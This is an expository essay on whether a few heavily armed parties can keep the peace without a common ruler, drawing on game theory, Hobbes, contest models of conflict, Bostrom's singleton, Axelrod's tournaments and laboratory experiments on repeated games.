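# Can a few heavily armed parties keep the peace without a ruler above them?

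## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

In the study of international relations, anarchy is a situation in which no authority stands above the parties to enforce agreements. It does not imply disorder. Two countries that trade, exchange ambassadors and have not fought for a century still live in anarchy with each other, because neither could take a grievance to a court able to enforce its rulings. Political philosophers have long asked whether parties in that position can stay at peace. Political scientists and economists have since studied the question with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Oye pointed out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985) that states with no ruler above them have produced wars and also concerts of great powers, arms races and also arms control, so anarchy alone does not determine whether they fight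 or cooperate.

The question is hardest when the parties are few and dangerous. Suppose that three countries, A, B and C, share the shore of an inland sea. Each has enough missiles to wreck the ports, power stations and army of either neighbour in an afternoon. They have signed a treaty not to fire their missiles or build more. If B breaks it, A can protest, rearm, fire back or ask C for help, but no authority above them can enforce the treaty. All three would rather live under the treaty than fight a general war, but can it hold?

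The assumption that all the parties prefer the treaty matters, because if even one of them prefers general conflict to general cooperation, conflict follows directly from what the parties want and there is no puzzle to solve. Oye calls this situation Deadlock, and passes on a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner to suspect it before asking why a common interest went unrealised. A, B and C do have a common interest, but there is no one to hold them to it.

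In *Choosing anarchy*, Kim and Wolford (2014) describe two options for such a group. It can accept an upfront loss to delegate punishment to a third party, which amounts to founding a government, or its members can do the punishing themselves. In the second case, their treaty has to be a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party keeps because it does better by keeping it than by breaking it, given how the others will respond. Goodwill helps but isn't required, since A may detest B and still not fire its missiles because it would lose too much by doing so.

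### Three meanings of peace

"Peace" might mean that nobody attacks, that nobody arms, or that every party survives and stays independent. These meanings are easy to confuse, and an argument that establishes one may not support the other two.

Suppose three armed parties, A, B and C, have no ruler above them. A and B could fight a border war every ten years and both survive indefinitely. All three could go a century without fighting while spending a fifth of their income on missiles. Or A and B could give C a joint ultimatum to which it submits, so that C disappears without being attacked. In an armed peace, nobody fights but the parties keep paying for weapons; in a disarmed peace, they have few weapons or none. This difference matters because arms have uses short of war. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that choose in each period how much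 to arm and whether to attack. In the model, arms also influence how the states settle their other disputes, so a state may have reason to arm even when it expects no attack.

Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, call a system stable if all its members survive. In their model, states compete for a resource that also lets them overcome adversaries, and no outside mechanism enforces agreements. They conclude that anarchy yields stability in at least one abstract world. This refutes the claim that anarchy must end in some member's elimination, but it leaves open how closely any real group resembles the model.

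### Temptation and fear

Suppose there are only two parties, A and B, and each must decide once whether to hold back or attack, without knowing what the other has decided. Two simple games show different reasons why both might attack even though both would prefer that neither did. The table shows A's points, and B's are the same with the roles reversed.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
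|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| A attacks, B holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Both attack | 1 | 1 |
| A holds back, B attacks | 0 | 0 |

The prisoner's dilemma goes back to an experiment in early 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts that Flood and Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two suspects. Each does better to confess whatever the other does, but both would get lighter sentences if both kept quiet than if both confessed. The four payoffs are called temptation (5), reward (3), punishment (1) and sucker (0).

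If B holds back, A gets 5 points by attacking and 3 by holding back. If B attacks, A gets 1 point by attacking and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better for A either way, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both attack and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

That result is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one per party, from which no party gains by departing alone. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. Mutual attack is an equilibrium here because a party that stopped attacking alone would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual restraint is not, because either party could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by attacking. Exchanging promises beforehand doesn't change this, because each party would still gain by breaking its promise.

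The stag hunt comes from a parable of Rousseau's. Hunters who have surrounded a stag will all eat well if everyone stays at his post. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit is sure of a small meal, but the rest go hungry. The table is the same as the prisoner's dilemma table except that the 5 and the 3 are swapped. If B holds back, A now does best by holding back too, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. It is also everyone's first choice.

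Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, and A can end up attacking because it doubts that B will hold back. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Holding back earns A 2 points more than attacking if B holds back (5 against 3), and 1 point less if B attacks (0 against 1). Holding back therefore has the higher expected payoff only when 2*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/3. If *p* is lower than that, A attacks even though it wants nothing that belongs to B.

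Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, lists reasons why such doubt arises among hunters who all prefer stag to rabbit. Another hunter might misunderstand the situation, chase a rabbit on impulse, or suspect that someone else in the group is unreliable. Voicing that suspicion makes matters worse, because it gives those who hear it a new reason to leave first. States also worry that a government content today may have a successor that is not. According to Jervis, the reasons to defect in the stag hunt are purely defensive, while in the prisoner's dilemma they are also offensive.

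The two games need different remedies. In a stag hunt, reassurance can bring about cooperation through inspectors, hotlines, visible restraint, or anything else that raises *p* above the threshold. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, reassurance is useless or harmful, because a party certain of the other's restraint gains 2 points by exploiting it. Cooperation then requires different payoffs or repeated meetings between the parties. Much of the disagreement about whether armed rivals can live together comes from disagreement about which of the two games they are playing.

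### Striking first

The stag hunt threshold depends on how much a party loses by holding back when the other attacks. First-strike advantage is the gain from attacking first rather than absorbing the other side's attack. Suppose that if B attacks while A holds back, A ends with −10 points instead of 0, but that if A also attacks, it weakens B's attack and still ends with 1. A now loses 11 points by wrongly trusting B, instead of 1. The condition becomes 2*p* > 11(1 − *p*), so A should hold back only if it is about 85 per cent sure that B will too.

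Oye writes that in games played once only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size. That is right for the prisoner's dilemma, where one choice is best whatever the other party does, but not for a stag hunt between parties unsure of each other. A ranks the outcomes in the same order in both versions above, but the confidence A needs that the other party will cooperate rises from a third to about 85 per cent.

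Destructiveness has this effect only when A can spare itself some of the damage by attacking first. If B's attack takes the same 10 points from A whether or not A attacks too, mutual attack falls from 1 to −9 and holding back while B attacks falls from 0 to −10. The gap between them is still 1 point, so the threshold returns to one third. Destructiveness alone can change the prisoner's dilemma, however. If mutual attack becomes worse than submitting to an attack, the game becomes Chicken, named after drivers who race toward each other and wait for the other to swerve. A party that expects an attack then does best to give way, so each side has a reason to look as though it never will.

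Belief in a first-strike advantage can lead to war even when it is false. In 1914, on Jervis's account, the continental powers thought that whichever army moved first could penetrate deep enough to disrupt the other's mobilisation, and each knew that the other thought so. Trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong. At sea, everyone understood that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications favoured the defender, so the navies prepared to defend themselves and stayed put. Jervis's general conclusion, that anarchy is most dangerous when attack is easier than defence, remains the usual view. But *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) extends Fearon's model and argues that a greater offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes under certain conditions.

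### The weight of the future

Most real rivals meet more than once. A party that expects to deal with the others again must weigh what it gains by cheating today against what it loses later. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one point received next period. A patient party has a discount factor close to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, 3 points next period are worth 2.7 now, and 3 points ten periods away are worth about 1. An endless stream of 3 points per period, starting today, is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30, compared with only 6 if the discount factor is 0.5.

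One reason for a low discount factor is impatience, and Oye mentions political leaders in their final term as an example. The other is that the relationship may end, which would stop the stream of payoffs. A government that cares about next year as much as this one, but sees a one-in-ten chance each year that the relationship will end, should behave as if its discount factor were 0.9.

Repetition can make restraint worthwhile. *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), a paper in *Science* built on a mathematical model and a computer tournament, showed how cooperation can rest on reciprocity and, once established, resist invasion by other strategies. But Oye adds a condition that matters for A, B and C. A situation counts as repeated only if one round does not alter the structure of later ones. Yearly decisions about military budgets roughly meet this condition, because next year's options will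 resemble this year's. A surprise attack when offence is dominant does not, because it changes what everyone can do afterwards, which makes it much like a game played once.

### Why three might be easier than twenty, and why it might not

Theorists generally expect cooperation to be easier in small groups, and Oye gives three reasons. First, when there are fewer parties, each has less to find out and negotiate. In the Cuban missile crisis two governments had to understand each other, whereas in July 1914 it was hard even to establish whose interests counted. Second, a larger group is more likely to include a member that gives little weight to the future, misreads the others or cannot control its own generals. Third, it is easier in a small group to punish only the party that cheated. If B cheats on A, A can retaliate against B and leave C alone, but under the alliances of 1914 retaliating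 against one member meant retaliating against its whole side.

The stag hunt gives a rough measure of the benefit of having few parties. Suppose that restraint is worthwhile only if every other party holds back, and that A considers each of them equally likely to do so, independently of the rest. With the original payoffs and two other parties, A must be about 58 per cent sure that each will hold back. With nineteen others, it must be 94 per cent sure of each. In a group of three, every member can also watch every other, so none can expect its own conduct to go unnoticed.

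Restoring the first-strike advantage, under which a party caught holding back loses 10 points, raises the trust that A needs in each of its two neighbours from 58 to 92 per cent. That is nearly as much as the group of twenty required without the advantage. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on the particular values chosen.

Oye's case for small groups also assumes that someone will be able to punish a cheat. If A's missiles destroy B's ability to reply, B can't punish A. A group of twenty would still have eighteen others who could, but a group of three has only C. C must decide alone whether to take on a country that has just won a war, and it may prefer a share of the winnings. It might even have joined the attack from the start. Jervis considers it almost necessary for compatible security that each state can expect allies and need not fear many attackers,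 but in a group of three, any alliance of two leaves the third without an ally.

States have mostly avoided this problem because of their size. Jervis observes that countries, unlike people, are hard to kill, and he quotes Adam Smith's reply to a friend who feared for England that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation." A party that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does before responding. Britain, secure on its island, could do this after the Napoleonic Wars, but Austria, with strong powers on every side, had to react to each disturbance before its meaning was clear. A, B and C have Austria's difficulty in an extreme form. Any of them may have to act on a suspicion, because by the time it had proof, it could be too late.

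### Five answers

There are five competing views on whether a few heavily armed parties can keep the peace without a ruler above them. The oldest is that they cannot, because temptation and fear will lead them to break any promise that nobody enforces. Abramson, Awad and Kenkel (2025) dispute this in *Designing Political Order*, with a formal model in which several armed parties can keep the peace wherever a monopoly of force can. A second view is that repeated dealing is enough, because a party that values the future will not give up years of cooperation for one gain. A third is that fear of retaliation keeps the peace, because a party that expects devastation in return will not attack, whatever it thinks of its neighbours. A fourth is that one member much stronger than the rest can keep order among them without formal authority. The last is that rivalry among three or more parties keeps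 the peace, because when one threatens to overpower another, the others have reason to step in.

These views differ over facts as much as logic. If one party can eliminate another for good, there is no next round of dealings between them to encourage cooperation, and there may be no one left to retaliate. An agreement that depends on punishing cheats is weak if the parties can cheat unseen or the others soon forget. Growth in the parties' power complicates nearly every view, because a party that expects to be weaker in ten years has a reason to fight now, and because neither dominance nor a balance of power stays fixed. The theorists behind these views mostly had people and states in mind, and whether their conclusions carry over to AI systems is a separate dispute. They also disagree about how long peace must last. Forty years may be a success for a treaty but a failure for a group that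 a single war would end.

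## The view that only a common ruler can keep the peace

Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known argument for a common ruler in 1651, near the end of the English civil wars. *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, the thirteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, bases the argument on people's equality rather than their wickedness. Some people are stronger than others, but the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others who feel threatened. So nobody is strong enough to be safe, and even the weakest can hope to get what they want. When two people want something that they can't both have, they become enemies.

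Hobbes then imagines someone who plants a field or builds a house with only his own strength to protect it. He can expect others to band together and take it, perhaps along with his life, and whoever takes it will then be in the same danger. Since everyone can foresee this, Hobbes thinks the reasonable response is "anticipation", which means mastering as many people as one can, by force or trickery, until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it beyond what their safety requires, so even those who would have been content with modest holdings must expand or eventually be overrun.

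Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition, "diffidence" (distrust) and glory. Competition resembles the temptation in the prisoner's dilemma, and distrust resembles the fear in the stag hunt. Glory fits neither game. People fight over a smile or a stray word to force respect from whoever slighted them and, by example, from everyone else.

Hobbes also defines war broadly, as a known readiness to fight, whether or not anyone is fighting. He compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days. By this definition, an armed peace is a kind of war. Nobody farms or builds in such a condition, because nobody can count on keeping the results. To readers who doubt this, Hobbes points out that they lock their doors at night, even with laws and armed officers to protect them.

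Hobbes concedes that the whole world may never have lived without rulers. But he argues that kings, who have no ruler above them, have always lived in the "posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. He adds that this does not cause the misery that individuals suffer without a ruler, because kings protect the industry of their subjects. If anarchy among kings is tolerable, the case for a ruler over them is much weaker than the case for a ruler over individuals, and Hobbes did not call for a world sovereign.

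But the concession depends on the weapons of the time. A seventeenth-century army on the border could keep a war away from most fields and workshops. Frontier forts would do little to protect A, B and C, the three countries on the inland sea, from each other's missiles, so in that respect they are more like Hobbes's individuals than his kings.

His argument also assumes that there are enough conquerors to frighten everyone else. Vanderschraaf (2006), in *War or Peace?*, uses a model to explore how many that would take. In the model, "moderates" most want mutual cooperation, "dominators" most want to exploit the cooperation of others, and all of them adjust their behaviour as they learn from repeated encounters. Some populations settle into peace and others into war, depending on where they start, but even a small percentage of dominators can gradually drive everyone to war. Vanderschraaf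 concludes that Hobbes was right about most realistic circumstances. It is harder to tell what this means for a group of three, because a single dominator would be a third of the group but the other two would have a good chance of working out which one it was.

### When anarchy lasts and when it collapses

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer offers a way to measure how strongly anarchy pushes parties toward war or conquest, something Hobbes did not provide. He regards anarchy as a fragile kind of order and asks what makes it last. His examples of anarchy include Chicago gangs under Prohibition, gold miners facing claim jumpers, and male elephant seals.

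Each party divides its resources between production and fighting. A formula called a contest success function turns fighting efforts into shares of what they are fighting over. For two parties that put in efforts *F*ₐ and *F*ᵦ, A's share is

*F*ₐ^*m* / (*F*ₐ^*m* + *F*ᵦ^*m*)

The exponent *m*, the decisiveness parameter, measures how strongly an advantage in effort becomes an advantage in results. If A puts in 20 units and B puts in 10, A gets 59 per cent when *m* is 0.5, 67 per cent when *m* is 1 and 89 per cent when *m* is 3. In *Anarchy*, a survey of economic models of the subject, Skaperdas (2005) suggests that the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War had a higher *m* than the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

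Hirshleifer concludes that anarchy lasts only if two conditions hold. The first is that *m* is low enough for extra fighting effort to bring strongly diminishing returns. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, puts the model's breaking point at *m* = 1. *m* matters because each party fights with what it won in the previous round. Suppose A holds 60 units and B holds 40, and each always spends half of what it has on fighting. If *m* is 0.5, A's share falls to 55 in the next round and keeps moving toward 50. If *m* is 2, A's share rises to 69, then 84, then 96, so A soon rules without anyone having agreed to a ruler.

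The second condition is that each party's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive. Suppose A, B and C start with 50 units each, and every unit not spent on fighting produces one unit of income. Each chooses the fraction to spend on fighting that will leave it with the most income once the shares have settled, given the fractions the others choose. With *N* parties, that fraction works out to *m*(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *m*). For three parties, the results are:

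| Decisiveness (*m*) | Share spent on fighting | Income left to each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 30 |
| 0.67 | 57% | 21 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 7 |

If each country needs 10 units to feed its people, anarchy fails when *m* is 0.9, even though that is below 1. Small groups do slightly better under the formula. When *m* is 0.5, each party spends 33 per cent on fighting if there are two parties and 49 per cent if there are twenty.

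According to Hirshleifer, anarchy can end in rule by one party, but it can also collapse into "amorphy", in which nobody holds anything long enough to defend it. Fish in the open sea live like this because their food moves around too much for them to guard a territory.

In this model, Hobbes's conclusion holds under some military technologies but not others. However, the formula covers only what a party can take from its rivals, not how much damage a loser can do. A country with ten missiles may be unable to conquer one with a hundred but still able to ruin its ports.

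Later models also weaken the link between decisive weapons and collapse. Hausken treats each side as a group of people who would rather leave the fighting to their comrades. Anarchy can then remain stable even when *m* is above 1, though a high *m* makes anarchy easier to upset and reduces the number of groups that can coexist. Eggert, Itaya and Mino (2010), in *A Dynamic Model of Conflict and Appropriation*, object that earlier models were essentially static and gave the parties no foresight. In their model, forward-looking parties compete over a shared stock that they also help to build. The parties both produce and grab, without disarming completely or fighting with everything they have, and more patient parties grab less.

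The number of parties may matter more than any of this. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) models families that accumulate power over generations and use it to compete for resources. In the model, competition pushes small societies toward sharing power equally, but in large enough societies it makes equal sharing unstable, and power ends up with a few families or just one. That is encouraging for a group of three, but the starting distribution of power also matters, because a weak family that falls far enough behind loses its incentive to keep up.

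### What it costs to stay armed

Even an anarchy that lasts can be wasteful. The models that Skaperdas surveys assume that parties with no courts above them cannot write enforceable contracts to limit their weapons, so each must give up some "butter" for "guns". Caruso, in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, solves the simplest case, in which two parties compete over everything they produce and *m* is 1. Each puts a quarter of their combined resources into guns. If each starts with 100 units, each puts 50 into guns and they divide the remaining 100 equally, so each ends up with 50 instead of the 100 it would have had if neither had armed.

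If one party starts with 120 units of resources and the other with 80, each still spends 50 on guns and ends up with 50 units of butter. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side has less to lose by giving up production, so it puts a larger share of its resources into guns and catches up. In Caruso's version, the richer side pulls ahead only when it has more than three times the poorer side's resources.

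Whether the two parties can agree to buy no guns depends on the formula for dividing the prize. *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, uses a formula under which A wins nearly the whole prize with the smallest effort if B spends nothing. Disarmament is therefore not an equilibrium in that model, even if both sides prefer it. Caruso describes an earlier model by Skaperdas in which complete disarmament can hold, but only if an unarmed party still keeps some share of the prize, extra weapons bring little advantage, and the two sides give up similar amounts of production to arm.

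Armed parties also have good reasons not to fight, because war is destructive and its outcome is uncertain. But a settlement doesn't necessarily reduce the number of guns. Suppose, following Skaperdas, that two sides contest a resource worth 100 units, *m* is 1 and war would destroy a fifth of the resource. If both sides expect war, each spends 20 on guns and can expect a net gain of 20. If they expect to divide the resource peacefully, according to each side's chance of winning a war, each spends 25 and has a net gain of 25. Both sides do better under peace, but they arm more heavily because there is more to bargain over. Rules of division that give less weight to threats lead to less arming, so Skaperdas thinks norms and international law can have real effects even without an enforcer.

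In Skaperdas's most worrying example, two states divide 100 units of butter in each of two periods, and each must spend 20 on guns. If they settle, each gets 30 per period. If they fight in the first period, each has an even chance of winning, but war destroys 20 units, so each can expect only 20. The winner eliminates the loser, however, and in the second period keeps all 100 units without buying guns. Each state can therefore expect 50 in the second period if they fight, compared with 30 if they settle. War is the better choice when 20 + 50δ > 30 + 30δ, where δ, the discount factor, is the weight a state gives to the second period. This holds whenever δ is above one half. He thinks that many wars of conquest, including those of Alexander and Napoleon, were gambles of this kind.

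In the example, the two states fight because the winner will rule alone. This complicates the case for a common ruler, since the prospect of one causes the war that a ruler was supposed to end.

### The modern form of the view

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has given the idea of a common ruler its most general form. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), he uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. It could be a world democracy or a dictatorship. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he adds that it could also be a single dominant AI, or a set of global norms that includes effective means of enforcing them. Rivals might therefore create a singleton by agreement, without one conquering the others.

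*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives Bostrom's reason for thinking that the world may need something like a common ruler. He describes today's world as a "semi-anarchic default condition" in which states have only a limited ability to stop their own citizens from doing terrible things, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would use almost any weapon. His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves that condition.

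Bostrom imagines the discovery of a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from simple materials. Peace among A, B and C would not protect against this, since the danger would come from their citizens. He also imagines a technology that makes it safe and tempting for a powerful state to strike first. His main remedy is extremely effective policing for the first danger and effective global governance for the second.

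Hobbes argued from permanent features of human beings, whereas this argument depends on inventions that may never come, so it is hard to refute with examples of peace. Three rivals may go fifty years without a war and still face disaster after a single discovery. Even without any discovery, small yearly risks add up. But good thinkers have gone wrong with arguments of this kind before. In *The Future of Man* (1951), Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with humanity extinct, reduced to barbarism or united under a government with a monopoly of major weapons, but none of these happened.

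### Rulers who prey on their subjects

A ruler strong enough to disarm A, B and C could also rob them. John Locke made this point against absolute monarchy in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), mocking the idea that people would protect themselves from polecats and foxes by letting lions devour them.

Economists have since tried to work out how badly such a ruler would behave. Skaperdas reviews a debate about rulers who in effect own the state and run it for profit. McGuire and Olson argued that this arrangement can be nearly efficient, because a secure ruler gains from having prosperous subjects to tax. Moselle and Polak found several problems with this argument. Konrad and Skaperdas added that the profits of ruling attract competitors. *Securing the Environment and Securing States* (2013) describes their model, in which peasants threatened by bandits may protect themselves individually,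 organise a common force, pay a single ruler for protection or fall under competing lords. The lords end up fighting one another, so anarchy among lords replaces anarchy among bandits. Skaperdas concludes that creating a hierarchy does not look like a promising way out of anarchy.

These are good reasons to fear a ruler, but they don't establish that A, B and C can keep the peace without one. Hobbes answered in a later chapter of *Leviathan* that the worst abuses of a government are slight compared with the horrors of civil war. Whether he was right depends on how likely war is without a ruler and how cruel the ruler would be, and the models don't establish either. The objection about competing lords also has less force against a world ruler, who would have no outside rivals. But the ruler's subjects would then have nowhere to flee, and if its wealth didn't depend on their work, it would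 have little reason to care whether they prospered.

### Restraint without a ruler

The political scientist Daniel Deudney rejects the choice between anarchy and hierarchy. He coined the word "negarchy" for an order in which the parties restrain one another through institutions, without any of them ruling the rest. In *Bounding Power* (2007), his leading example is the United States before the Civil War, where the states kept their own militias and the central government had divided powers and a small army. *Dark Skies* (2020) extends the idea to the whole planet. Deudney argues there that mutual restraints could limit the violence available to states. He fears that expansion into space would encourage a world hierarchy, and he sees these restraints as an alternative to it.

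For A, B and C, such restraints might mean storing warheads far from missiles, under guards from all three countries. An attack would then take days to prepare, and the other two countries would see the preparations. This arrangement would not require anyone to trust a common ruler.

The difficulty arises when a member decides to throw off its restraints. The American union held for some seventy years, but when eleven states left it in 1860 and 1861, the rest brought them back by force, and the central government came out of the war much stronger, as Hobbes would have expected. Deudney's defenders can reply that seventy years is a long time and that the conflict over slavery was unusually bitter. Still, guards and storage rules can only slow down a country that is determined to get past them. It needs some other reason to comply, such as the value of future dealings with the other two or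 the fear of their retaliation.

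## The view that repeated dealing is enough

Hobbes saw part of the case against his conclusion. Later in *Leviathan* he replies to a "fool" who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever doing so benefits him. He argues that nobody survives a state of war without allies, and that a known promise-breaker will find allies only if they misjudge him. In *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976), the political theorist Michael Taylor used similar reasoning to argue against Hobbes. Taylor treated life without a state as a prisoner's dilemma that the same people play repeatedly. He showed that they may cooperate voluntarily if they care enough about later rounds and each cooperates only as long as enough of the others do.

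In the 1980s the political scientists Robert Axelrod, Robert Keohane and Kenneth Oye made a similar case about states. If they are right, A, B and C need no ruler to enforce their treaty, because each can punish a breach by withdrawing its own cooperation.

### When cheating stops paying

Suppose A and B play a prisoner's dilemma every year, with the same payoffs as before (5, 3, 1 and 0) and no known final year. Both follow a rule economists call grim trigger. Each holds back until the other attacks, then attacks every year forever.

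If A keeps the peace, it scores 3 every year. If it attacks, it scores 5 this year and 1 in every later year. Attacking therefore gains A 2 points this year but loses it 2 points in every later year. With a discount factor of δ, those losses amount to 2δ/(1 − δ) today, so A does at least as well by keeping the peace if 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2, which means δ must be at least 0.5.

The same steps work for any prisoner's dilemma. Call the four payoffs *T* (temptation), *R* (reward), *P* (punishment) and *S* (sucker). Keeping the peace for ever is worth *R*/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Keeping the peace is at least as good when

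δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

A government with a discount factor of 0.9 is well above this threshold and would hold back even if a lone attack were worth 21 points instead of 5. The threat behind the rule is also believable. Once each side expects the other to attack every year, its best reply is to attack too, so it gives up nothing by carrying out the punishment.

Cooperation breaks down if the parties know which year will be the last. If the game ends after ten years, no one can punish an attack in year ten, so both sides attack then. But if both will attack in year ten, neither gains by holding back in year nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to year one. Oye thinks this matters little in international politics, because governments seldom know which round is the last. The problem still gives A, B and C a reason to avoid a treaty with a fixed expiry date.

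### Axelrod's tournaments

The threshold shows that grim trigger can keep the peace between two parties that both use it, but not how to play against someone whose strategy is unknown. Axelrod investigated that question with two computer tournaments, which he described in his 1984 book *The evolution of cooperation*. The book has the same title as the 1981 paper.

For the first tournament, game theorists from five disciplines submitted fourteen programs. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against one that chose at random, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The winner was the shortest program, Anatol Rapoport's "tit for tat", which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It averaged 504 points a game, compared with the 600 it would have earned from constant cooperation by both players and the 200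 from constant conflict.

The top eight programs were all what Axelrod called "nice", meaning they were never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last few rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. One of the others, Joss, played tit for tat but defected unprovoked about a tenth of the time. When it played against tit for tat itself, its first unprovoked defection set off a long exchange of reprisals, and after its second, both programs defected in every remaining round. Joss finished that game with 241 points to tit for tat's 236, but it would have scored hundreds more if both had cooperated throughout.

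Grim trigger came last among the nice programs. It punishes defection as heavily as possible, which lets it sustain cooperation at such a low discount factor, but after one defection it loses the gains from any later cooperation. Tit for tat punishes each defection only once, so it needs a higher discount factor. A player facing it can alternate between defecting and cooperating, scoring 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. With these payoffs, alternating beats steady cooperation whenever the discount factor is below two thirds.

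Sixty-two programs entered the second tournament, in which each round had a small chance of being the last. Although all the entrants had read an analysis of the first tournament, tit for tat won again. A more forgiving program, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament but came twenty-fourth in the second. Some entrants had written programs to exploit forgiving ones. Axelrod proves that no strategy is best against all others when the future matters enough, so tit for tat's victories are evidence only that it does well against many kinds of opponents.

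Mutual defection can also last. If everyone else always defects, a lone cooperator loses by cooperating, however patient it is. A small cluster of cooperators can break this pattern. Suppose that A and B play tit for tat with everyone, C always attacks, each pair plays separately and the discount factor is 0.9. A and B each earn 30 points from each other and 9 from C, for a total of 39. C earns 14 from each of them, for a total of 28, but would have earned 60 by cooperating with both. In a group of three, two reciprocators may therefore be enough to persuade the third to cooperate, provided that they can still retaliate after C attacks. Axelrod's game assumes that they can, since no player can eliminate another.

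His best-known historical case is the trench warfare of the First World War. The same small units faced each other for long periods, and between big battles they often avoided doing each other much harm. French troops in one quiet sector never fired first but returned two shots for every one they received. The generals opposed such arrangements, which suggests that enemies can practise reciprocity without friendship or orders. But the troops still attacked when told to, so these arrangements reduced the fighting but did not end the war.

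### Making reciprocity work between governments

One way governments can bring their situation closer to Axelrod's game is to divide a large bargain into small ones. Oye gives the example of a deal to exchange thirty billion dollars for a billion barrels of oil. The parties are less tempted to cheat if they split the deal into a series of payments and deliveries. In the same way, A, B and C could each scrap ten missiles a year instead of all of them at once, so that cheating in any one year would gain little.

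The parties can also link issues. If B is tempted by a one-time gain, A can threaten to end a trade agreement that benefits B every year. Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) explains that international institutions help with such bargains by defining violations, gathering information about who is complying and bringing many issues into the same negotiations. None of this requires enforcement power, and Keohane thought that institutions could keep cooperation going after the country that had led it declined.

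Reciprocity also requires a government to control its own side. Oye notes that arms makers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when a rival has cancelled its own. It may also be easier to win domestic support for a steady policy than for one that changes with a rival's behaviour. If C's generals won't disarm when A and B do, C can't play tit for tat even if its president wants to.

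Repetition can even make matters worse. In Chicken, where mutual attack is the worst outcome for both sides, a party may refuse to give way today so that others will give way tomorrow. Oye thinks a credible policy of reciprocity can offset this, because a party that expects others to respond in kind also expects future mutual attacks. The worry about repetition is serious for rivals with missiles, since a single mutual attack might destroy everything that a reputation for refusing to give way was supposed to win.

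### What the folk theorem proves

The general result behind this view is the folk theorem. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, state it for games in which everyone sees what everyone else has done. If the players are patient enough, an equilibrium can support any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some pattern of play would produce them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least what it could secure when the others play to minimize its payoff. With the payoffs above, that minimum is 1 point a round.

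Lasting peace, at 3 points each, passes both tests, as do many other arrangements. Suppose A attacks every second year while B always holds back. A averages 4 points a year and B averages 1.5, still more than the 1 point B would get from permanent conflict. If any departure from the pattern leads to permanent conflict, this arrangement is an equilibrium whenever the discount factor is at least 0.85. B in effect gives A tribute because it values its future points. Permanent conflict is also an equilibrium, at any discount factor.

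So the theorem shows that peace without a ruler is possible among patient parties, but it gives no reason to expect peace rather than tribute or war. Dal Bó and Fréchette report in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin, two economists who helped to prove the theorem, later called the theory of repeated games "somewhat disappointing" because it makes no sharp predictions.

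With three or more players, the general theorem needs a further condition, which in effect lets the group punish one member while rewarding those who do the punishing. Grim trigger doesn't need this condition because it punishes everyone at once. If B cheats, A, B and C all return to permanent conflict, even though C did nothing wrong. C may then prefer to overlook the offence, and if B expects that, the threat no longer deters B.

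### What people do in the laboratory

Because theory allows so many outcomes, economists have turned to experiments. In a typical one, pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma for money, and after each round a computer randomly determines whether there will be another. The chance of another round serves as the discount factor. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled results from 15 papers, in which 2,415 people made more than 157,000 choices.

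People cooperate more when another round is more likely, and this effect grows with experience. For one set of payoffs, the pooled data imply that raising the chance of another round from about 10 to about 90 per cent increases cooperation in the opening round from 49 to 62 per cent among people playing their first repeated game. By their fifteenth game, with a new partner every time or nearly every time, the same change increases it from 20 to 81 per cent. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* found that people cooperated less in games with a known last round than in games of the same expected length with a random ending, as the theory predicts.

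The threshold is necessary for much cooperation but far from sufficient. By the seventh game, 14 per cent of people cooperated in the opening round when the chance of continuing was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, compared with 49 per cent when it was high enough. About half the people in the second case therefore still gave up a cooperative equilibrium that would have made both players better off.

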